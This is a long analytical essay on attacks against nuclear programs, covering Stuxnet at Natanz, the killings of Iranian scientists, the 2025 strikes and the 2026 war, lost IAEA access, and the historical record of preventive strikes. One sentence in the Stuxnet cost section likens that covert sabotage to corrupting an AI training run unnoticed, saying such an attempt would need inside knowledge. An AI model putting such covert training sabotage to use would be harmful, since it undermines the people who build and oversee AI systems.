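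Sanger's sources gave a different account, in which a new variant of the worm brought down 1,000 centrifuges about a week after officials told President Barack Obama that the worm had escaped onto the internet. But security researchers first reported Stuxnet publicly in the summer of 2010, and the inspectors' counts show the big loss at least five months earlier. The officials may have merged two episodes, or the worm may have escaped earlier than they said.

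### How long did it delay Iran?

Sanger said the official internal estimate was that the attack delayed Iran's progress toward a weapon by 18 months to two years. Israeli officials also became less alarmed in public and began predicting a later date for an Iranian bomb. The Los Angeles Times (2011) found this striking because they had repeatedly predicted a bomb too early (by 1999, by 2005, by 2011). Albright warned that Iran could still build a bomb before 2015.

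Jones thought the belief in a delay was comforting but false. The number of cascades enriching uranium fell by 20 to 23 percent for about 18 months, but output rose because Iran got about 75 percent more from each centrifuge than before. If output had fallen by the same percentage as the number of cascades, Iran would have lost about four months of production. By August 2010 it had made 1,900 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which Jones considered enough for one bomb if enriched further.

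The table suggests one reason why the breakages reduced output so little. Most of the machines that Iran disconnected had been spinning empty in November, and the six cascades that were enriching uranium kept doing so. Iran had presumably meant to use the 12 empty cascades too. If, without the worm, they had enriched uranium for the whole of the next year as productively as the rest of the plant, they would have added about 490 kilograms, or six months of production at the 2010 rate. That is a generous estimate of the loss, since it attributes every idle cascade to Stuxnet, but it is only a third of the lower official figure.

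Other outside estimates are lower. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher, puts the setback at under three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. In a February 2011 update, Albright's group called the effect "significant," according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). But in the same update, quoted by the Iran Times, the group said Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. It added that Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had already installed about 9,000 and broken another 1,000 in routine use, so losing 1,000 more to Stuxnet was serious.

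Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence of damage inconclusive and the 2009 version of the worm badly timed. She argues that the attack may even have helped Iran by showing it how exposed its plant was while the plant was still small. But Iran would have benefited overall only if it would otherwise have stayed careless and a later, larger attack would have done more harm.

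The official estimate could be right only if it counts something other than uranium. Sanger said that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built far better centrifuges if its engineers had not spent months looking for faults. The plant also kept underperforming. By October 2011 it was making about 150 kilograms of enriched uranium a month, but *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that it needed disproportionately more machines to do so. Nobody has shown how much of this the worm caused. The officials also had an interest in believing that their operation had worked, whereas anyone can check the inspectors' numbers. Those numbers fit a delay of a few months much better than one of two years. Iran's low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

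### The price of staying hidden

Stuxnet took far more money and skill than an ordinary hack. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that it showed how hard such an attack is, and that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states rather than making weak states their equals. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, he debates this with the Oxford scholar Lucas Kello, who had written that defending against cyberattacks is enormously expensive. Lindsay replied that the Bush administration reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's program, on top of what it had already spent on its intelligence agencies, while Iran had left default passwords in place.

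In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. The attackers spent most of their money on intelligence. Engineers keep much of what they know about running a plant in their heads, so the attackers needed human spies as well as hackers. Anyone trying to corrupt an AI training run unnoticed might need similar inside knowledge.

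The operation may still have been worth its cost, even if it delayed Iran's program as little as Slayton estimates. She thinks each side valued the program at around $10 billion a year. If a year's delay was worth that much to the attackers, a month's delay was worth about $800 million.

Secrecy also limited how much damage the attackers could do. If they had wrecked the whole plant at once, Iran would have known it was under attack and looked for the cause. So they broke machines at a rate that Iran might mistake for bad luck. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen summarizes, argues that in general an attacker who wants more speed, intensity or control usually has to give up some of the other two, and that secrecy makes all three harder to achieve. Jason Healey, another specialist in cyber conflict, answers that repeated attacks can add up, and that states have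 been cautious partly because they haven't yet fought for high enough stakes.

The attackers could not easily measure their success either. Satellites can photograph the damage from an air raid, but much of what outsiders knew about Stuxnet's effects came from the IAEA's cameras and centrifuge counts, which existed only because Iran still admitted inspectors.

A cyber weapon can be used more than once, contrary to what people often say. Stuxnet's makers used theirs several times between 2007 and 2010, changing it as they went, because Iran had not found it. That ended when the worm was discovered, because security companies around the world analyzed it and published fixes, which Iran got for free. In mid-November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enriching uranium at Natanz without giving a reason. Albright and colleagues suggested that it was either dealing with damage or removing the worm.

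The need for surprise also makes cyber weapons hard to use as threats. As Lindsay points out, an attacker who reveals a weakness to prove that a threat is real gives the victim a chance to fix it. If the attacker withholds the details, the victim may not believe the threat.

### The worm's escape and Iran's reply

Stuxnet spread far beyond Iran. Symantec, which helped decode it, counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010. Sanger was told that the worm had started inside Natanz and got out on an engineer's computer. But Albright and colleagues note that it had to spread from computer to computer to have a good chance of reaching an isolated plant, so some of the spread resulted from its design. It did little harm elsewhere because it acted only on equipment like that at Natanz. But it gave every government and criminal group a working example to study, and Albright and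 colleagues worried that someone might adapt it to attack American power grids.

Iran never retaliated with military force. Its officials played down the damage, as Syria's had after al-Kibar, and the head of its atomic agency said that vigilance had prevented any harm. Several scholars cited by Aanonsen think cyberattacks can relieve pressure because a government can act without bombing anyone and the victim can choose to ignore the attack. The operation may also have helped persuade Israel to put off bombing Natanz, which it did not do until 2025. Israel had other reasons to wait, including American opposition and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

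Iran built up its own hacking forces. In August 2012 malware erased the data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and from late 2011 to 2013 hackers repeatedly blocked the websites of American banks. US officials blamed Iran for both. Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably spurred Iran's cyber operations and strengthened its resolve to enrich uranium. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis 2012) denies that the worm made the world more dangerous, since states were already attacking each other's networks constantly. Iran's motive is also uncertain. The United States was cutting Iran off from the world's banks and oil markets in those years, and a government angry about sanctions might well have attacked an oil company and some banks even without Stuxnet.

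### The killings and the explosions

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers with links to the nuclear program, three with bombs and one with a gun. Iran blamed Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied involvement, and the United States denied any part in the last killing. In November 2010, a bomb killed the physicist Majid Shahriari, and another wounded his colleague Fereydoon Abbasi the same day. Within three months Abbasi was running Iran's atomic energy agency. The program had many trained people by then, and killing a few did not visibly slow enrichment. The killings may have frightened others away from the work, but outsiders have no good way to measure that.

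Killings are also harder for a government to overlook than broken machines. In February 2012, a month after the fourth killing, a magnetic bomb wounded an Israeli diplomat's wife in New Delhi. Israel blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

The best-known victim was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons research before 2003. A remotely controlled gun killed him outside Tehran in November 2020. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and cutting back inspections unless other countries lifted sanctions. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021.

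By then somebody had started attacking Natanz with explosives. On 2 July 2020 a blast and fire wrecked a workshop where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials admitted this could slow production of the new machines, and later announced they would build a replacement workshop inside a nearby mountain. On 11 April 2021 an attack cut the power to the enrichment halls. Zetter explains in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that a blackout could do lasting harm even if workers restored power quickly, because centrifuges have to slow down gradually. If the main and backup supplies fail together, the rotors can vibrate until they break, and the uranium gas inside them turns solid. Albright suspected this had happened.

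Iran announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, which no civilian power reactor needs, and it began within the week. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the sabotage. Iran was then negotiating to restore the 2015 agreement, which Washington had abandoned in 2018, so it may have wanted the extra leverage anyway. But the attack gave it an occasion to act, and the damaged plant could still enrich to that level. In June 2021 another act of sabotage hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and damaged some of the IAEA's cameras there. Iran removed the rest and kept the agency from replacing them until December, so for about six months inspectors could not see how many new centrifuge parts the workshop was making.

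## What did the 2025 strikes on Iran destroy, and what followed?

In June 2025 Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Much of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium probably survived, and no inspector has seen it since. In February 2026 the two countries began a much larger war against Iran, and the war was still unresolved in December.

### Iran's program on the eve of the attack

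Iran kept enriching uranium to 60 percent after the sabotage of 2021. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms at that level by 13 June 2025, the first day of the attack. This estimate should be close, because inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran also had 184 kilograms enriched to up to 20 percent and about 6,000 kilograms enriched to up to 5 percent.

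The 60 percent uranium contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, enough for ten bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per weapon. The Associated Press (2025) also gives ten. Iran had added 32 kilograms of this uranium in the four weeks before the attack, about three quarters of what another bomb would need.

Iran would first have had to enrich the material further, but by the standard enrichment formula, this last step takes only a little over 1 percent of the effort of making a bomb's worth from natural uranium. If 5,000 early-model centrifuges need a year for the whole process, about 700 could do the last step in a month. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges, many of them faster models. To rule out a bomb, an attacker therefore had to destroy either the uranium or almost all of the centrifuges, including any hidden ones.

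Iran would also have had to turn the uranium from gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said when the attack began that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. Even by his account, Iran did not yet have a bomb, so the attack was preventive.

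Inspectors already had an incomplete view of the program. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 agreement, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA's remaining cameras and other equipment for that monitoring removed. The IAEA says it can never reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made after that. Its inspectors still visited the enrichment plants often. They were at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom, on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot plant at Natanz the next day.

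On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency it planned to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit the site on 13 June, but the bombing began before they could.

### Twelve days in June

Israel attacked two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. It killed much of Iran's military command and, by its own count, at least 14 nuclear scientists. One of them was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bombing in 2010. Israeli aircraft hit Natanz, Isfahan, the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and an unfinished reactor near Arak.

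The United States had bombs that could reach the halls at Fordow, which Israel lacked. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of them, each weighing about 13.6 metric tons, on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The American attack lasted 25 minutes. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

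The IAEA assessed the damage from commercial satellite images.

| Site | What Iran did there | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | Enriched uranium to 5% underground | Extensive, with signs of direct hits on the halls |
| Natanz, pilot plant | Enriched uranium to 5% and 60% | Surface building destroyed, underground part extensively damaged |
| Fordow | Enriched uranium to 5%, 20% and 60% | Probably "very significant" |
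| Isfahan | Turned uranium into gas, metal and reactor fuel | Several plants damaged, including the area for making metal |
| Karaj and Tehran | Made and tested centrifuge parts | Two buildings destroyed at Karaj, one hit in Tehran |
| Khondab, near Arak | Built a reactor and made heavy water for it | Reactor hit, heavy-water plant out of operation |

Satellites can photograph surface damage at Fordow but not the centrifuge halls inside the mountain. Grossi, the IAEA's head, expected heavy damage there because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. This is a good reason to think most of the centrifuges broke, but no outsider has gone in to confirm it.

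### How large was the setback?

President Donald Trump announced within hours that the American bombs had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. On 24 June reporters obtained a preliminary assessment in which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, with low confidence, that the strikes had set the program back only a few months. The next day CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Grossi said in an interview broadcast on 29 June that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and then admitted it was serious.

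These estimates differ partly because they don't all measure the same thing. Rebuilding plants the size of Natanz and Fordow could well take years, but setting up several hundred centrifuges in a hidden hall might take months. With access to the uranium already enriched to 60 percent, those centrifuges would be enough to make material for a bomb.

Nobody has reported any enrichment in Iran since the strikes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said enrichment stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. Grossi said in late 2025 that Iran did not appear to be enriching, according to Kurdistan24's *'Urgently Needs to be Addressed': IAEA Loses Track of Iran's Enriched Uranium*. The pause has therefore lasted about 17 months, much longer than the leaked assessment suggested. But the analysts were estimating how soon Iran could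 recover, and Iran may have decided not to try while Israel and the United States were threatening to bomb it again.

### Where is the uranium?

On the first day of the attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved. Since then, Iran has told the agency nothing about where the enriched uranium is or how much is left.

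Some of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and perhaps most of it, may be in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent there. The tunnels appear to have survived the bombing, and the agency and Western governments believe that much of the material is intact, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Satellite images had also shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, but they don't show whether the vehicles were taking uranium out, clearing rubble or blocking the way in.

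The status of the fourth enrichment plant is almost as uncertain. Diplomats think it is also in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but not whether it held any nuclear material. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or condition. The plant would matter little if it were empty, but if it had a few working cascades, it would be the most direct route from the surviving uranium to a bomb.

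### How the inspectors lost access

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In late August inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which Israel had not bombed.

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran took no steps to carry it out at the bombed sites, though inspectors returned to many of the undamaged ones that autumn (IAEA 2025). On 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution demanding an account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under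 the threat of attack.

Access shrank again after the 2026 war began. Inspectors visited Bushehr in early June, and in the autumn it was again the only site they saw. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, refused any inspection of the bombed sites until there were agreed rules for wartime inspections, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In early December he said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

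Iran explained its refusal in a November statement to IAEA members, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It argued that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nothing guaranteed it would not use the information for further attacks. The argument is self-serving, since secrecy would also help Iran if it were hiding uranium. But it is hard to dismiss, because if inspectors located the stockpile, Iran's enemies would learn roughly where to strike.

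The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the treaty obliges Iran to admit inspectors regardless. Their statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), also cites the IAEA's view that no technical or safety problem now prevents a visit. In September 2026 they asked the IAEA's board to report Iran to the UN Security Council. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026) explains that the agency's statute requires such a report after a finding of breach, but that the board had put it off since June 2025 to give Iran time to change course.

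### The war of 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of people while suppressing protests, and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. Trump told Congress that month that Iran had restarted its nuclear program. On 27 February the IAEA reported activity it could not explain at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The agency had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon.

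The United States and Israel attacked the next day. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Israel's defense minister called the attack preemptive, which is a poor description because Iran was negotiating at the time and denied any plan to attack the United States. Trump said he wanted to overthrow the Iranian government as well as keep it from getting a bomb.

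Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states, where it hit oil facilities, airports and data centers. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Gulf's oil, which caused the largest oil supply disruption on record. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

A ceasefire began on 8 April, but both sides repeatedly broke it. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States blockaded Iran by sea. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that gave negotiators 60 days to agree on final terms. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait. By November the war had killed thousands of people and, by the Pentagon's estimate, cost the US military $48.3 billion.

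The attackers did little damage to the nuclear program in this war. According to the IAEA, they damaged the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz in the first days and severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab in late March. Israel also said it had destroyed a secret underground site for weapons work. The enrichment plants were already out of action, and bombing the Isfahan tunnels again might only have buried the uranium more deeply. The IAEA's June reports differed very little from those it had issued just before the war, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change Despite War*.

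The fighting came close to working reactors. One attack damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr. On 17 May a drone hit an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to use diesel generators, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2026). Begin and Olmert had avoided this danger by striking reactors before they started up, but neither side could count on avoiding it in a long war with many targets.

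Trump has insisted that Iran hand over its enriched uranium. In the spring, negotiators tried to postpone the nuclear questions, and by November the talks were deadlocked. Eslami said in December that Iran's leader had not authorized any talks.

### Which consequences did the 2025 strikes cause?

The strikes stopped enrichment at the three plants and ended the IAEA's knowledge of the uranium stockpile. Inspectors had been checking the 60 percent uranium regularly until the bombing forced them out, and Iran passed a law against cooperating with the agency a week after the ceasefire. The agency's lack of knowledge about centrifuges dates from Iran's decisions in 2021 and 2022, which followed the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement, the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the sabotage at Natanz. The agency's board had also found Iran in breach of its obligations before the strikes began.

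Other consequences were only partly due to the strikes. In September 2025 the UN restored its old sanctions on Iran at the demand of Britain, France and Germany. The three countries complained about the missing inspections, which the strikes had interrupted, but they had already threatened before the attack to restore the sanctions, and their right to do so was about to expire. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in response to a diplomatic resolution about uranium that inspectors could no longer see because of the war.

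The 2025 strikes were probably one of several causes of the 2026 war, though it is harder to say how much they contributed. They left a large stock of uranium in an unknown place, so Trump could assert that Iran had restarted its program and no inspector could check. The first campaign had also been short and had killed no Americans, which may have made a second one seem low-risk. But the killing of the protesters, Iran's missiles, Netanyahu's lobbying and the hope of bringing down a weakened government were also causes, and they had little to do with the damage at Natanz. Without the 2025 strikes there might still have been a war, perhaps with Natanz and Fordow as its first targets.

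In 2025, when the attackers were aiming mostly at nuclear and military targets, Iran answered the American bombing with one salvo at one base and left the Strait of Hormuz open. It blocked the strait in 2026, after the attackers had killed its leader and called for the overthrow of its government.

### Did the strikes work?

Supporters of the strikes can argue that the attacks kept Iran from making more highly enriched uranium. At its May and June 2025 rate, Iran would have added about 650 kilograms enriched to 60 percent by December 2026, enough for about 15 more bombs. That estimate is somewhat high, because Iran was using up its 20 percent uranium to maintain that rate, but without the attack its stockpile would almost certainly be much larger now. The bombing also damaged the equipment for making uranium metal, which a bomb's core requires, and the killings removed people who knew how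 to do the work.

They also point out that Iran has no known bomb. This is weaker evidence, because Iran had no bomb before the strikes either, and American analysts did not think it was making one.

Critics answer that the strikes missed what Iran's program most needed and hit what Iran could replace. Ten bombs' worth of uranium is as dangerous as twenty-five if a country wants only a few weapons. Before the attack, Iran would have had to enrich that uranium in plants that inspectors visited every few days or weeks, or remove it while inspectors were watching, so other governments would probably have had some warning. Now Iran would make the attempt at a site that inspectors have never visited.

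Much of this disagreement is about how well foreign spies can replace inspectors. Israel had penetrated Iran's government deeply enough by June 2025 to find scientists in their homes, so Iran would run a great risk by moving its uranium or starting up a secret plant. That may be why it seems not to have done either. But spies missed 55 tons of Syrian reactor fuel for years, and the United States is now offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, which suggests that there are still gaps in what it knows.

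The strikes therefore reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but they also made it harder for outsiders to track the enriched uranium it already had. The loss of production has been large and has lasted 17 months. Whether it outweighs the loss of monitoring depends on what has happened to the 441 kilograms. If they are still in a sealed tunnel, the strikes gained valuable time. If Iran has moved even a tenth of them to a hidden hall with working centrifuges, it may be closer to a first bomb than it was in June 2025.

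Critics also say that the attacks gave Iran stronger reasons to want a bomb. This is plausible, because Iran had stopped short of building one and was still bombed twice, and the second war killed the leader who had issued a religious ruling against having one. However, the public evidence comes mostly from members of parliament, who do not decide whether to build a bomb.

On 20 September 2026 a lawmaker submitted an urgent bill to leave the NPT. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that its supporters argued staying in would "bring nothing but losses." Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, told reporters that higher officials had ruled out leaving. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal could hurt the country, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate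 (2026). Jafar had given Saddam similar advice in 1981. On 23 November the committee's head, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). In early December Iran was still a member of the treaty, and Eslami was promising to rebuild the bombed plants.

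## What does the whole record of attacks on nuclear programs show?

By one count, states attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007, mostly during wars already under way. The attacks usually delayed the target's program modestly or not at all. Governments also planned several other attacks but decided against them, which helps explain why some countries built nuclear weapons without being attacked while others lost their reactors.

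### Sixteen attacks

After Israel bombed al-Kibar in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting every known case since 1941 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In their first study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they used the cases up to 2000 to examine when states do this. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had already fought each other, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies conflicted. A link with past fighting as strong as the one they reported would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, and other researchers got the same figure when they reran the analysis in 2020. The rerun confirms the calculations, but it doesn't test the original judgments about what counts as seriously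 considering an attack.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or of international condemnation held attackers back.

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined the 16 attacks and concluded that those in peacetime had delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombs often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. The raid set back production by a few months, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

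The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Scholars still dispute whether the raid on Iraq delayed its program, so the raid on Syria's al-Kibar reactor is the only clear success before 2025.

Attackers also choose their targets. Iraq and Syria were easy ones because each program depended on a single reactor. Governments that expected to fail mostly did not try, so the average result of past strikes probably overstates what a strike on a typical program would do. The poor wartime results fit this explanation, since a government already at war has less to lose by bombing a target it may miss. But selection can also make strikes look less effective than they are. If attackers target the most determined governments, those governments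 may rebuild quickly for reasons unrelated to the strike.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that strikes delayed a program most when the target was still far from building a bomb, which is when strikes are hardest to justify under international law.

### Attacks that governments considered and declined

China's program alarmed President John F. Kennedy more than almost any other foreign development. One of his officials recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered measures ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack, but saw "no guarantee" that even open force would make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Burr and Richelson (2001) published the Chiefs' study in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*.

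Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful analysis. In April 1964 he compared four ways to attack China's nuclear facilities, which Burr and Richelson (2000) describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. American bombers could destroy the facilities only with a very large number of flights. Taiwan's air force was too weak, and the United States had no agents in China who could attack on the ground. A team of 100 parachuted Taiwanese saboteurs could do great damage but not destroy a facility completely.

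Johnson expected an attack to delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, with better air defenses, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also thought the threat was smaller than Kennedy believed, because the United States could destroy China and China could not do the same in return. He did think a strike would help by giving India and Japan less reason to build their own bombs.

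Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack if China was openly violating worldwide arms control agreements. But he expected China to have tested a bomb before anyone could negotiate such agreements, and doubted that the Soviet Union would go along with an American attack. American officials sounded out the Soviets in 1963 and again in September 1964 but did not win their support.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear program. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American intelligence had expected the bomb to use plutonium, because analysts thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. But the plant had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, and the bomb used that uranium. Chinese workers had assembled the device by 19 August, so an attack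 ordered in September would have come too late to keep China from making its first bomb, unless it happened to hit the bomb itself.

Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's nuclear program would have done far more harm than good, since China remained cautious after it got the bomb. They are probably right, but Robert Johnson also had good reason to worry about India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan followed with its own program.

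The Soviet Union considered attacking China five years later, when China already had nuclear weapons. Chinese troops had killed about 50 Soviet soldiers in a border clash in March 1969. On 18 August, a Soviet intelligence officer, Boris Davydov, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The State Department put the odds of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly." *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) leaves open whether Davydov was testing a real plan or trying to frighten China.

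If the threats were meant to frighten China, they worked, but China kept its nuclear program. A study by CNA, an American research organization, calls this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a rival to negotiate. Fuhrmann notes that nuclear-armed states have generally been no better than others at getting their way by threats. The threats also made an accidental war more likely, because Chinese leaders came to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, fled Beijing in mid-October and put their few nuclear weapons on alert.

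India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, in a joint operation with Israel. According to Fuhrmann, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved one plan and then called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 1984 Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites. Each country could therefore expect to lose some of its own facilities if it struck first, and in 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

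The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994, after IAEA inspectors found irregularities there and North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. William Perry, the US defense secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it." North Korea had no known nuclear bomb, but it had thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would stay in the NPT and receive power reactors. North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years, longer than the delay Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China. The agreement then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

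These decisions fit badly with the statistical finding that fear of retaliation and condemnation does not deter attackers. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because the military costs looked too high. One explanation is that a government that plans an attack and then drops it still counts as having seriously considered one. Fear of retaliation could therefore stop many attacks without reducing the number of governments that plan them. There have also been so few actual attacks that statistics could easily miss a moderate effect. The archives are better evidence on this point, and they show that officials worried about both retaliation and condemnation.

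### Why did nobody bomb India, Pakistan or Israel?

India, Pakistan and Israel built their arsenals outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without losing a facility to a preventive strike. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all members when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear facilities. Treaty membership mattered less than whether a hostile state was strong enough to attack and could expect to do so without serious consequences.

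Israel's enemies wanted to attack its nuclear program but were too weak to do so. Egypt had plans to destroy the Israeli reactor at Dimona in 1967, but Israel wrecked most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of that year's war. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona after the raid on Osirak and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither was interested. India's most likely attacker was Pakistan, which was weaker and could expect damaging retaliation.

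Pakistan is the most informative case because it looked like a typical target. It had fought three wars with India, and a general ruled it for most of the 1980s. Fuhrmann points out that every state attacked before it had the bomb was undemocratic, but Pakistan shows that an undemocratic state can avoid attack. Pakistan could hit back at India's reactors, and the United States needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

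Such a friend makes an attack riskier, because the attacker may have to face the friend as well. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in the *Appendix* to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, therefore recorded which enemies were most likely to attack each state that might seek the bomb, and which side, if any, the nuclear powers would take.

Two other statistical studies support this picture. *Unfair Fights*, whose replication data are public, covers rivals of states that sought nuclear weapons. It finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state, and less likely between near-equals than scholars had long assumed. The stronger side can be more confident of winning and expects to lose less. A study published by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research program at George Washington University, finds that a state's risk of being attacked grows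 as it gets closer to the bomb. The risk drops sharply once the state has the bomb, but not below the risk for states that never sought it. Both studies look at military conflict in general, so they are weaker evidence about raids on particular buildings.

A state that can build a bomb quickly but has not done so is thus in a dangerous position. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) makes the same point about Iran, based on Iranian policy from October 2023 to January 2025. It concludes that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly failed to deter Israel and the United States, and that Iran became less secure as its program advanced. Iran's leaders came to fear that showing off the program would invite an attack rather than prevent one. They tried to calm relations with other countries while quietly continuing work that would help them build a weapon.

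An attack on Iran became more urgent in this period, but it also became easier, because in 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. Japan has had the means to build a bomb for decades, and nobody has attacked it. It has an American security guarantee, and no neighbor thinks it is about to build one.

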